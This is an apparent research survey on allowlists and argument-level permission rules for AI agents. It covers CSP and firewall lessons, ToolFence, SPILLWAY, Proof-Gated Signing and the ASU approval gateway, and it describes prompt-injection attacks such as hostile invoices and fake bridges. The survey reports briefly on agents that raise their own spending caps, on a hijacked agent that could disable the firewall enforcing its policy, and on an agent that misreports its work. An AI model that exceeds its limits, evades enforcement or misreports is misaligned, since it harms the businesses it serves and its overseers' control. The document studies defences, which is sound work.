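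Stricter policies would have broken many websites. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) describes an experiment by Steffens and colleagues, who tested whether sites could adopt a policy without the two settings that weaken it most. At 86% of sites, the pages' JavaScript would have prevented this because it added small pieces of code directly to the page, which a strict policy forbids. A site's owner may not be able to rewrite such code, particularly if it comes from an advertising or analytics company, and must then choose between a weak policy and none.

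Policies can also become less secure over time. For *Complex Security Policy* (2020), Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive's copies of web pages to follow 10,000 highly ranked sites over several years. Some allowlists that looked secure contained expired or mistyped domains, which an attacker could register and use to supply scripts. The expired domain on Salesforce's allowlist in the ForcedLeak case was therefore a kind of mistake already documented in 2020.

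Many sites that wrote a Content Security Policy never used it to block anything. The policy can run in a report-only mode, like the audit mode in application control, in which the browser reports what it would have blocked but loads it anyway. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026), summarising the work of Roth and colleagues, notes that adoption rose tenfold between 2014 and 2016 but that 56% of sites never switched from report-only mode to enforcement. Their owners had written a list but got no protection from it. Presumably the reports kept showing harmless content that the policy would have blocked, so there was no obvious time to switch.

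The 2016 percentages show that a defence can be widely used and officially standardised while most of its lists give little protection against the attack it was built for. Those figures are a decade old, and later studies covered different questions instead of repeating the count, so we can't use them to determine how many of today's policies would fail.

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed to stop listing sites altogether. In their method, the website puts a fresh random value, called a nonce, on each approved script, and the browser runs only scripts with the right value. An attacker who inserts a script can't guess the value. A site can also use a fingerprint of the script's contents instead of a nonce. A further setting lets an approved script load others it needs, so the owner doesn't have to list every supplier. The researchers say this method is far easier to deploy than an allowlist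 of domains.

### Firewall rules and email exemptions

A firewall usually refuses any connection that no rule permits, so its rules are an allowlist of connections. Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, examined the rules of 37 corporate firewalls for a study published in 2004 and found that companies often enforced badly written rules. He repeated the work in 2010 with 84 sets of rules for firewalls from two manufacturers, and the rules were still poor. In both studies, more complicated sets of rules tended to contain more errors. In the second, the rules on newer versions of the firewall software were no better than those on older versions.

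Neither sample was random, and both are old. The link between complexity and errors is more useful than the exact number of errors because it suggests a cause. Each new rule interacts with existing ones, and an administrator who adds one for an urgent request may not see what else it permits. But complicated networks may also be harder to protect, so deleting rules wouldn't necessarily remove a proportionate number of errors.

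Email systems have a different kind of allowlist. It exempts listed senders from the spam filter, while mail from everyone else can still arrive after a check instead of being refused by default. An administrator might add a supplier's domain after complaints about missing invoices. Because the entry switches off another defence, a criminal who forges the supplier's address or breaks into its mailbox can also send messages that skip the usual checks.

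Microsoft responded by limiting what its customers' exemptions can do. Its email service ignores lists of allowed senders and domains when it finds malware in a message or is highly confident that the message is phishing. An exemption can still let through a newsletter that looks like spam. Anthropic similarly suspended users' broadest command entries in auto mode, whereas Codex let a command that matched an entry run outside the sandbox.

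### What carries over to agents

The small firm's office agent does one job with an allowlist of ten entries, and the list could stay the same for months. This makes the agent similar to a public kiosk that runs only a web browser, which Sedgewick and colleagues considered well suited to application control. They thought application control impractical in small offices, but their objection was to managing a collection of computers that people use for all sorts of things.

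A coding or research agent's needs change from day to day. It may need a package registry and a database on Monday, then the documentation of a company that nobody in the organisation had heard of on Tuesday. Application control works best with a consistent set of programs, and ASD's figures suggest that even government agencies often fail to keep the list in order, despite a legal duty and fairly stable office software. An organisation that gives such an agent one permanent list will be under constant pressure to lengthen it, until it covers everything the agent has ever needed.

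A separate list for each task would be shorter. The organisation could delete it when the task ends, so its entries would have less time to go stale. This is easier with an agent than with an employee, because software can start each task in a fresh sandbox with its own settings. However, a person or a model has to write all those lists, and a model should do so before it reads anything from strangers.

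Audit mode is useful for agents too, but if the firm lets the office agent run freely for a month and then lists every site it visited, a hostile invoice arriving that month can add a site to the list. Sedgewick and colleagues' rule about scanning only a clean computer suggests building the list from a trial on old invoices the firm knows to be genuine, with no new email coming in. The firm should also set a date for turning on enforcement, because many websites never turned it on.

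An agent's allowlist has to withstand attacks more often than older allowlists did. A Content Security Policy matters only when a site has a scripting bug, and developers can fix the bug. Application control matters when someone has already reached the computer or persuaded an employee to open a file. With an agent, an attacker only has to get text into the model's input, and developers have no general fix for prompt injection. A hijacked agent can also already use everything on its list, whereas an intruder on an office computer has to find out which permitted programs are useful and learn to misuse them.

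For the same reason, the web's best remedy, the nonce, doesn't transfer easily to agents. A nonce marks a website's genuine scripts, and it works because the site's owner writes those scripts while the attacker writes the false one, which lacks the mark. A hijacked agent writes both the useful requests and the harmful one, so if it can mark its own requests as genuine, it will mark the harmful one too. The mark would have to come from somewhere the hostile text can't influence, such as the user's device.

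The Australian government's Information Security Manual now recommends requiring human approval before an AI application takes any sensitive or high-impact action. The previous version told organisations to have the software flag actions they had defined as risky, according to ASD's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026). Organisations still have to decide which actions need approval, and they should choose only a few, because Claude Code's users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see.

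## Rules that also check what is sent

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the office agent to email the monthly report to the firm's accountant. If an administrator adds the email tool to the agent's allowlist, a hijacked agent could send any file to anyone. A rule that lets the agent send only this report to this recipient would permit the task and block nearly everything an attacker would want to do with the email tool.

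The narrower rule checks the action's arguments, the values an agent supplies when it uses a tool, such as a recipient, a file or an amount. The office agent's payee list already does this for account numbers, and OpenAI's exact-URL check does it for web addresses. A rule can also depend on where a value came from, or on a prediction of what the action will do.

### Fixed limits on arguments

Some products already enforce rules on the arguments an agent sends to a tool. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool requests and checks each one against the customer's rules. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway permits a refund only if the user is John and the amount is under $500.

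Such checks are not yet standard. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three frameworks for building agents. All three control which tools an agent can use, but none checks the arguments of each request by default.

A limit on single actions can also miss the harm that several actions do together. If a rule caps each payment at $500, a hijacked agent can make ten payments of $499. Rules on running totals address this, but InfoQ (2026) describes how easily they go wrong. In an example from AWS, an agent with a $5,000 cap requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers permits all three, because none has completed yet. A rule that differs by one word, adding up requested transfers instead, refuses the third.

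Fixed limits suit values that rarely change, such as the accountant's address. Many agents need to write to different people for each task, and a list of everyone they might contact would protect very little. For these agents, the allowed values should depend on what the user has just asked for.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to use the search result to locate the file, but that result may also contain a request to send a copy to a stranger. The paper's system lets the agent use the file's location, because it fills in an action the user requested, but refuses the stranger's address, because it adds a new action. The system kept attack success at or below 0.63% in four main tests. *AgentCap* (2026) similarly lets policy writers mark arguments, such as a payment's recipient,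 that must come from a trusted source.

### ToolFence and the source of each value

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that writes new rules for each task. It focuses particularly on attacks that use a permitted tool but change its arguments. For example, a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, and hostile text from elsewhere makes the agent pay the same amount to a different account. An allowlist that checks only which tool is used would permit this payment.

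ToolFence works in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a separate model reads the user's request and a reviewed description of the tools, and writes a set of permissions for the task.
2. Each permission names a tool, the number of times the agent may use it, and the required source of each sensitive argument. An account number might have to appear in the user's request, or in the output of the tool that reads the bill.
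3. An ordinary program compares each action with the permissions. It checks the actual values, the stage of the task and the number of uses left.
4. If the agent needs a step that the permissions don't cover, another model judges whether the user's request requires it. If so, the system adds a permission, and the agent must propose the action again for the program to check.

The limit on uses would stop the office agent from paying the cleaning company three times for one job.

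The researchers tested ToolFence on four collections of attacks. The table shows the results with one of their four models, Qwen3-max.

| Attacks | Attack success without ToolFence | With ToolFence | Harmless tasks completed without ToolFence | With ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data (AgentDojo) | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Hidden instructions and planted memories (Agent Security Bench) | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
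| Hostile tool descriptions (MCPTox) | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| Attacks spread over many steps (AgentLAB) | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

A simpler defence, which only restricts which tools the agent can use, did almost as well against the AgentDojo attacks, letting 1.5% succeed, because most of them needed a tool that the user's task didn't. However, the agent completed only 48.3% of harmless tasks under this defence. ToolFence's main advantage in this test was therefore that it let the agent complete more tasks.

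The argument checks made a bigger difference on Agent Security Bench. With Llama 3.3, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% without those checks. Removing the model that reviews missing permissions hardly affected security, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. With ToolFence, the agent took 1.63 times as long on a sample of 200 tasks.

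Long attacks remain the biggest weakness, succeeding 20.1% to 38.3% of the time, depending on the model. They spread hostile text over several records until a harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model may then grant a permission that is too broad. The attack texts weren't tailored to ToolFence, so an attacker who had studied it might do better.

Checking a value's source doesn't help if the source contains false information. In a separate test, ToolFence permitted five of 285 unauthorised actions, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. For the same reason, a rule that takes the office agent's account numbers from invoices would accept one from a hostile invoice, so the firm still needs its payee list.

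A value can come from a trusted source and still not be the one the user meant. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tests a system that compares each sensitive value with the user's intent. The system blocked such values, but it completed only 46.7% of harmless tasks, or 93.3% when someone could confirm the unclear ones. The researchers gave it a correct statement of the user's intent, which a real product would have to work out.

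### SPILLWAY and the choice of recipient

In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) avoid writing rules for every task by relying on the labelled fields in which tools return much of their data. An email tool, for example, returns the sender's address separately from the message body, where injected instructions usually arrive. Software can therefore collect plausible recipients from the labelled fields without using a model.

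SPILLWAY decides separately where an action may go and what text the model may read. For the first decision, a program collects addresses and account numbers from the identity fields of tools that only read data. When the agent tries to send, share or pay, the program permits the target if the user named it, or if it came from an identity field and doesn't also appear in free text. A few fixed rules cover recipients that the user described indirectly.

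For the second decision, another set of fixed rules removes text that looks like an instruction to the agent. They also remove claims that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. A hostile invoice might contain such a claim about the cleaning company.

The target check sometimes refuses legitimate actions, such as sending a report to an address given in the meeting notes. A model can review many of these refusals, but never one whose target was in the text that SPILLWAY removed. When the researchers switched off this removal, the reviewing model approved a transfer to the attacker's account for a task to "pay the bill".

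The main test used AgentDojo's standard attack with three models and four groups of tasks. Attacks succeeded 30.5% of the time on average against undefended agents, while none of the 2,847 attempts against SPILLWAY succeeded. Agents with SPILLWAY completed 52.2% of harmless tasks, compared with 54.0% without it. Under attack, they completed 47.4% of tasks, compared with 41.7% for undefended agents, partly because the hostile text no longer distracted them.

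The average loss was small, but completion of harmless tasks that used Slack fell from about 68% to 57%. This may be partly because SPILLWAY blocks adding people to a workspace or channel unless the user has named them.

The researchers also replayed attacks written by a model trained to hijack agents. These succeeded 56.8% of the time against an undefended agent and 0.6% against one with SPILLWAY, although the agent with SPILLWAY completed only 26.3% of its tasks. An agent with another defence, DRIFT, completed 42.8% of its tasks, but 6.4% of the attacks succeeded. The attacking model could not adapt its attacks to SPILLWAY. All the agents in these tests ran on small or older models, so the figures may not hold for current models.

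SPILLWAY's guarantee covers attackers who control only free text. It doesn't cover someone who emails the firm, because they also control the sender's address, which is an identity field. Lim and colleagues tested such attacks in 126 combinations of tasks and attacks, and none succeeded. But only one had succeeded against the undefended agent, so the test is weak evidence that SPILLWAY stops them.

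The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful content sent to a legitimate recipient. For example, the target check could let the office agent email the customer list to the paper merchant. Developers must also declare which arguments are targets whenever they add a new set of tools.

### Proof-Gated Signing and the effect of a transaction

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) describes software that checks what a cryptocurrency transaction would do to the owner's wallet. A transaction can be harmless when the software checks it and harmful moments later, because a price has moved or someone has replaced the code of a program it uses. Ghosh calls this state drift. Cursor had a similar problem over a longer timescale, because the command behind an approved MCP server could change without a new approval.

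The system works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a transaction to a guard program. Only the guard holds the key that signs transactions.
2. The guard runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain. It records the changes in the wallet's balances, in who may spend from it and in who owns its assets.
3. It compares these changes with the owner's policy. A solver, which searches for counterexamples, checks that the policy would hold at any price within 0.5% of the current one.
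4. The guard sets conditions for the real transaction, such as the minimum a payee must receive. The solver proves that any outcome meeting these conditions also satisfies the policy on losses.
5. The wallet runs the transaction and checks the conditions in a single operation. If one fails, the whole transaction is cancelled.

In the tests, the policy limited the loss *L* on each transaction according to the value *V* leaving the wallet:

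*L* ≤ 0.03*V* + $25

Payments to approved payees count towards neither figure. An exchange of $10,000 could therefore lose at most $325. Total losses in a session could not exceed $5,000.

Ghosh compared several defences on 140 harmful and 120 harmless scripted scenarios.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios completed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | $12.18 million |
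| Plain allowlist | 100 | 100 | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check, without step 4 or 5 | 81 | 117 | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 | 117 | $42,000 |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, something changed after the check. Simulation alone missed all 50, and the allowlist missed 40 because those transactions used only listed names. Under Proof-Gated Signing, the wallet cancelled 40 of the transactions, and the other 10 went through but gained the attacker nothing.

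All nine of Proof-Gated Signing's failures involved a dishonest exchange that took about 1.8% of each trade, a loss the policy allowed. The session budget kept the loss below $5,000 each time, but an attacker could start again in the next session. The plain allowlist stopped this attack because the exchange wasn't on it.

The three harmless transactions that Proof-Gated Signing refused were large trades. Longer sessions led to more refusals, partly because ordinary fees count towards the budget. In five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, 183 of the 200 went through, and the budget caused nine of the refusals. The checks also added 46% to the typical processing cost.

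Ghosh designed both the defence and the scenarios, and says the results don't predict how well the defence would work against real attacks. The guarantee depends on accurate prices and a sensible policy, and doesn't cover collectible tokens or permissions that someone signs outside the blockchain.

An independent audit also found that the first version of the guard credited the amount the agent meant to pay rather than the amount the payee received, so a token's owner could have taken part of the payment as an unnoticed fee. Ghosh fixed this, but a more detailed rule gives its author more chances to make a mistake.

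### The wallet trial

Ghosh also had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku, operate a test wallet. Each model did ten tasks, six of which contained hostile text, for a total of 20 episodes and 12 attacks.

Eight of the 12 attacks failed because the model didn't carry them out. Both models ignored a false invoice and an advertisement for a fake exchange. Neither paid a made-up fee, although Haiku abandoned that task. Opus also refused to join a fraudulent token giveaway or hand over ownership of a vault. Haiku reported trying to do both, but a safety filter in the software running it blocked the attempts before they reached the guard.

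In the remaining two episodes, both models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge. A bridge, such as Across, moves cryptocurrency between blockchains. Proof-Gated Signing refused the deposit because money would leave the wallet and nothing would come back. The plain allowlist also refused it, because the bridge wasn't on the list.

In a scripted version of the same attack, Ghosh asked a model to judge five deposits. It approved them all, whether or not it could see the simulated result. A deposit to a fake bridge looks just like a deposit to a real one, so the model had little basis for rejecting them.

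Proof-Gated Signing would refuse real bridges as well as fake ones, since both take money without immediately returning any. Ghosh concludes that the owner would still need an allowlist of genuine bridges, and that spotting fakes would then depend on how good that list is.

Twenty episodes are too few to estimate how often either model would fall for such attacks. Ghosh also told the models they were using a test network, which may have made them more careful than they would be with real money.

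### When a simple list is enough

A simple allowlist is enough when a hijacked agent can't do serious harm with anything on it. For example, it could include the tax authority's site, because a stranger can't easily collect data from it. A simple allowlist also works well when the attack needs a destination that isn't on the list. In Ghosh's scenarios, it stopped every payment to an attacker's own address, every lookalike address and every fake bridge.

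One weakness of the list in those scenarios was that it blocked 20 harmless transactions because they used legitimate services it didn't include. Blocking unlisted services would matter little to a firm with two suppliers, but it could make a trading agent almost useless.

Finer rules help most with permitted actions that become harmful when one argument changes, such as paying, sending, sharing or deleting. The table revisits the harmful actions that the office agent's simple lists permitted.

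| What the hijacked agent tries | A finer rule | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the customer list to a stranger's folder | Upload only files the bookkeeper has named, to folders the bookkeeper has named | A named file contains private data |
| Pay the cleaning company three times for one job | One payment per invoice, up to the agreed monthly price | An inflated invoice stays under the limit |
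| Search the firm's files for passwords | Search only the invoice folder | Someone has saved a password there |
| Move unpaid invoices out of sight | Move an invoice only after the accounts show its payment | The accounts contain a mistake |
| Tell the bookkeeper that all went well | None, because the rules cover only actions | The bookkeeper believes it |

Ordinary software can enforce most of these rules without a model, but thinking of them all and keeping them accurate is harder. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, because whoever wrote it left out an exception or misunderstood a tool.

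### Who writes the finer rules

The designs differ in who or what does this work. In ToolFence, a model writes the rules for each task. In SPILLWAY, developers label the tools' arguments once. In Proof-Gated Signing, the wallet's owner sets the loss limits and chooses the approved payees.

Administrators often know what they want to permit but can't express it in a formal language. AWS lets them describe a rule in plain language. A model then translates the description into code, and other software checks that code. *ActGov* (2026) describes a similar process in which an administrator must also confirm the rules before they take effect.

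Models can help translate written requirements into rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that, on a medical benchmark, model-written rules covered much more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded ones. But the translation can fail badly without checks. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) asked a model to turn 372 written statements into code. With a single prompt, it produced a working rule that passed all their tests for 15.3% of the statements. Breaking the job into steps and checking each one raised this to 50.3%.

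In most of the single-prompt failures, the model produced no rule at all, which is harmless in one sense. Rules that ran but permitted too much were more dangerous. In three of five cases, for example, the model dropped the condition that people may see only their own records. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but an administrator could easily miss such an omission. Even the 50.3% pass rate may overstate how often the rules were right, because a rule can pass the tests without matching what its author meant.

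The user could also write the rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

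The people who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the others did. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The study included no prompt injection, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the others, so the exact difference is uncertain. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to review them.

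## Who may change the list

Even a carefully written allowlist protects a firm only while a hijacked agent can't edit it. But the list has to change as the firm adds and drops suppliers, so someone needs the right to edit it. An attacker who can't get past the list may try to deceive that person instead.

### Six candidates

Permission to edit the list could go to the agent itself, its user, the author of a project's settings file, an administrator, a second model, or several people who must all agree. The table compares these options using rough judgements.

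| Who decides | What they can go by | How an attacker could deceive them | How long a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Every detail of the task | Put hostile text in something it reads | Seconds |
| The user | What they asked the agent to do | Make a harmful request look routine | Seconds, if the user is at the computer |
| The author of a project's settings file | What the project seemed to need when they wrote the file | Get a change into the project | No extra time once the user trusts the project |
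| An administrator | The organisation's rules and contracts | Send a plausible request through an employee | Hours or days to decide, then usually up to an hour to reach users' computers |
| A second model | Whatever the software shows it | Make the request's description misleading | Seconds |
| Several people together | What each of them has checked | Deceive all of them, or one whom the others trust | Hours or days |

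The agent knows the most about the task but is also the easiest to deceive. When the office agent reads a new supplier's invoice, it learns which account number is missing from the payee list, but the invoice's author chose that number. An administrator at a large company is harder for that author to reach but may never have heard of the supplier.

Nobody judges individual requests under a project's settings file, because its author wrote the entries in advance for everyone who would copy the project. Claude Code therefore treats a user's personal settings for a project differently from settings that came with it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies allow rules in the personal file without asking whether the user trusts the folder, unless that file came with the project.

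A second model can review requests quickly and doesn't get tired, but if it sees only the agent's description of a request, whoever controls the agent also controls all the evidence the model uses to judge it.

Requiring several people to approve a change to the allowlist is safer than requiring one only if each checks it separately. Agents of Chaos describes two agents that encouraged each other while both relied on the same Discord account. A business owner who approves a new supplier because the bookkeeper already has makes the same mistake.

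It makes sense to let the agent or its user propose entries, since they know what the task needs, and to have someone who can check the facts against another source approve them.

### Additions and removals

A wrong addition gives an attacker access until somebody notices, which may take months because nothing stops working. A wrong removal usually just interrupts work. If the bookkeeper deletes the paper merchant by accident, the next payment fails, the merchant complains and the bookkeeper restores the entry.

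More people should be allowed to remove entries than to add them. Any employee who reads that attackers have taken over a listed domain should be able to suspend it without waiting for a meeting.

It isn't always obvious which changes count as additions. Deleting a prohibition lets the agent do more, so it needs the same checks as a new entry. Replacing the account number in an existing entry needs them too, even if the supplier's name stays the same. Restoring a deleted entry also needs a check, because the supplier's details may have changed.

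Removing an entry can also do harm. An agent that can't reach the source of its security updates keeps running with known flaws, and an agent that can't reach the tax authority's site may miss a deadline. If the office agent could delete entries, an attacker could use it to stop the firm from paying its suppliers. The agent could perhaps be allowed to suspend an entry for a few hours, provided the software notifies the bookkeeper straight away.

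### Why the agent should only ask

An agent's requests to change the list are useful because the agent is often the first to discover that an entry is missing. Its approval is worthless as a safeguard, because an attacker who has hijacked the agent can give it. An agent may also loosen its own limits without being hijacked. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL* that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap at least once.

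An agent that can't edit the list may still be able to turn off the program that enforces it. Torassa (2026), in *La allowlist que igual deja salir el .env*, describes this flaw in VT-Agent-Firewall, a program Torassa wrote to check the actions that Claude Code and Codex propose. The firewall blocks any action its policy doesn't allow, and it stopped the agent from editing the policy file. But it didn't protect the two coding agents' own settings files, which determine whether the firewall runs. A hijacked agent could change those files, and the next session would start without the firewall.

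The policy could also change without the agent editing it. It was in the project's folder, so when the agent switched to another version of the project, that version's policy could replace it.

Torassa addressed both problems in version 0.4.0:

- The firewall now protects the coding agents' settings files, including ones that don't exist yet, because creating such a file can do the same damage as editing it.
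- A user can have the firewall store a fingerprint of the approved policy. If the policy changes, the firewall refuses every action until a person has reviewed the new version and stored its fingerprint.
- The user has to keep the fingerprint outside the project. Otherwise, anyone who rewrote the policy could also replace the fingerprint.

As with other fingerprints, every legitimate change to the policy needs a new review, so a team that edits its policy daily may be tempted to store each new fingerprint without reading the changes.

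Torassa concludes that a policy is only a suggestion if the agent can change it. The same is true if the agent can switch off the program that enforces the policy.

### Settings that only an administrator can change

A company can keep its rules where users normally can't edit them. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes several ways to do this for Claude Code. An administrator can put a file in a protected system folder on each computer, use the company's device management software, or store the settings on Anthropic's servers. These settings override everyone else's, though users can make a few security settings stricter.

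The method affects how quickly a change arrives. Claude Code reloads the file as soon as it changes, but checks device management settings every 30 minutes and Anthropic's servers every hour. Some server changes also take effect only after the developer accepts them in a dialog, and a session that has been open for weeks may lag behind. An hour's delay hardly matters when the change adds a supplier's site, but it is a long time to keep trusting a domain that attackers have just taken over.

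Locked settings still have gaps:

- A developer with administrator rights on the computer can edit them. An agent that obtained those rights could presumably do so too. Device management software can put the original settings back on a schedule.
- If a company sends settings by more than one method, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most of what is in the others. It doesn't warn the user, although a status command lists the sources it skipped. A security team could carefully update a file that has no effect.
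- Sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, never fetch the settings that a company stores in Anthropic's administrator console. A company that keeps its rules only there has no such rules in Cowork.
- The settings apply only to Claude Code, so a developer can use a different tool.

Mistakes in the settings file can also weaken an allowlist. If the list of approved MCP servers is invalid, Claude Code safely treats it as empty and permits no servers. But if a typing error makes the whole file unreadable, Claude Code reports the error and continues without any of that file's rules.

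Codex separates requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. A rule that an administrator mistakenly sets as a default therefore gives little protection during a session, although Codex restores it the next time it starts. According to OpenAI, the requirements can include a list of domains that only administrators may extend. Administrators can also require that a model, not the user, review requests for approval.

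Small firms rarely have device management software, but they can copy the basic arrangement. The office agent could run under a computer account that can read the payee list but not change it, while the bookkeeper edits the list from another account.

### Two conditions for a useful approval

Locking the list prevents unauthorised edits, but someone still has to approve the authorised ones. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent cannot produce the approval, and the approval covers exactly the action that the software then carries out.

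An owner can easily break the first condition by accident. Circle, a company that offers cryptocurrency wallets for agents, emails the owner a one-time code at login. It warns owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, because anyone who can read the code can log in and change the wallet's spending policies. Circle also sends a second code whenever someone sets a policy, such as a list of permitted recipients, but this protects the list only if the agent can't read the second code either.

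The requirement that an approval cover the exact action comes from payment security. Under European rules, the code a customer enters for a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, and the customer must see both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. For an allowlist, this means the bookkeeper should approve a particular account number, because an approval to "add the new supplier" could cover an account the bookkeeper has never seen. Cursor's approvals had this weakness when they covered only an MCP server's name.

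Many tools for building agents don't yet meet the second condition. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten of them and could measure this in eight. In four of those, something could change the action between approval and execution. None of the seven tools they could measure for it limited how many approvals an agent could request in one run. They tested only each tool's documented approval feature, and a careful developer can add further checks.

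The researchers built a defence called ASU, short for Agent Step-Up, to meet both conditions:

1. The agent sends a proposed action to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't control.
2. The gateway rewrites the action in a standard form that includes every detail, and stores it.
3. It creates an approval card from the stored action and shows it on the user's phone. The agent's own explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
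4. If the user agrees, a passkey on the phone signs a fingerprint of that action.
5. The gateway carries out the stored action. If the agent tries to resubmit it with different details, the gateway refuses. Each approval expires and works only once.

For an allowlist, the proposed action would be a change to the list. The agent could request an entry as often as the gateway allows, but it couldn't write the card, sign the approval or change the entry afterwards.

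Kodathala and colleagues also checked the design with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols. They proved that ASU carries out an approved action only if the user really did approve it, provided three assumptions hold. The user must decide from the card's trusted details, not from the agent's explanation. Only the owner can register the first passkey. The page on the phone must show the same action that the passkey will sign. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

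### How ASU performed in tests

To test the card, the researchers used 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers. They showed each model 23 attacks and 11 near misses, harmless requests that an approver might mistake for attacks. Sometimes they showed the model only the agent's description of the action, and sometimes the card.

| | Agent's description | ASU's card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the models caught | 30% | 98% |
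| Harmless near misses that they refused | 0% | 16% |

Every model caught more attacks with the card. In one example, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added another recipient without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the agent's description, and all 15 refused when the card listed both recipients.

The 16% may overstate how often the card would cause false refusals in real use. The researchers replaced the text of messages with obvious placeholders, and 88 of the 103 false refusals cited a placeholder as the reason. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders can't explain why the models caught so many attacks, since only 81 of 1,348 correct refusals mentioned one. But the researchers designed the card and wrote the small set of examples themselves, so other attacks might get past the models more often.

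In these tests, the researchers simulated human subjects with a program that missed details at assumed rates. The results therefore show which parts of the design matter under those assumptions, but not how many attacks a real bookkeeper would catch.

When the agent kept asking, the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated person, even though ASU limited the number of requests and locked the agent out after three refusals. Without those limits, it succeeded every time. A limit reduces the number of requests, but each one it allows is still a chance for a mistake.

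The agent's explanation also helped attacks succeed in some simulations. When a simulated person believed whatever the agent wrote, ASU's card protected them no better than a card the agent had written, and attacks succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. The 15 language models did about equally well with and without it. Leaving the explanation out of a request for a new payee therefore seems safer, since the bookkeeper needs the account number more than the agent's reasons.

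ASU also lets a user tick "allow similar", which approves later actions in advance, much as an allowlist entry does. The approval lasts for a limited time and can't cover a new recipient. In one group of simulated attacks, offering this option reduced the attacks' success rate from 20% to zero when the user was fairly attentive, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the user was careless, because a single tick also approved later actions. This supports checking a new allowlist entry more thoroughly than a single payment.

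The researchers also simulated people who became more likely to approve as they saw more prompts. Asking about every action let 35% of attacks succeed, and asking about none let 62% succeed. Asking only about amounts and new payees let 31% succeed, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of these policies changed under different assumptions about tiredness. Still, real users approve nearly every routine prompt, so it seems sensible to save their attention for rare and important decisions, such as changes to a payee list.

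ASU did no better at stopping attacks than a trusted card on the agent's own computer. This was almost inevitable, because the experiments never gave the attacker control of that computer's screen. A phone should help when an attacker has taken over the computer. The phone's signature also lets the firm show later what someone approved.

### Waiting periods and second approvers

An approver may notice a mistake the next day. Cryptocurrency exchanges allow for this by imposing a waiting period before anyone can send money to a new withdrawal address.

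Gemini's *Address Book* explains the exchange's rules for customers outside Europe. If several people share an account, an administrator or manager proposes an address and another must approve it. The address becomes usable seven days later, and customers can still send money to existing addresses in the meantime. The sole user of an account can choose whether to have the waiting period. Gemini's *What is Withdrawal Protection* adds that switching the waiting period off also takes seven days.

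Other companies use shorter delays. MaiCoin's *Withdrawal locking period FAQ* describes an optional lock that lasts 24 hours for each new address, and customers can't shorten it. In May 2024, Coinbase held new addresses on its main exchange for 48 hours but removed an address as soon as the customer confirmed the deletion. On its international exchange, Coinbase let customers turn on the allowlist immediately, but turning it off took 24 hours.

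Hex Trust's *What is Wallet Address Whitelisting?* describes a 2024 system with a separate approver. A request lapsed if the approver ignored it for 24 hours. This is a good default because an attacker gains nothing when the approver is too busy to answer.

| Company | Change | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, shared account | Add an address | Second administrator or manager approves, then seven days pass |
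| Gemini | Switch off the waiting period | Seven days pass |
| MaiCoin, with the lock on | Add an address | 24 hours pass |
| Hex Trust, 2024 | Add an address | Approver agrees, then a waiting period passes |
| Coinbase's main exchange, 2024 | Add an address | 48 hours pass |
| Coinbase's main exchange, 2024 | Remove an address | Customer confirms |
| Coinbase's international exchange, 2024 | Turn the allowlist on | Nothing |
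| Coinbase's international exchange, 2024 | Turn the allowlist off | 24 hours pass |

Changes that make theft easier take effect more slowly than changes that make it harder. Gemini and Coinbase also impose a delay on switching off the protection itself, the kind of change Torassa's firewall had failed to guard against. Coinbase's *Vaults* describes a similar rule for newer settings that can require a delay, several approvers or both for outgoing transfers. A customer who changes those settings must first meet whatever delay or approval requirements are already in force, so someone who breaks into the account can't simply remove the delay.

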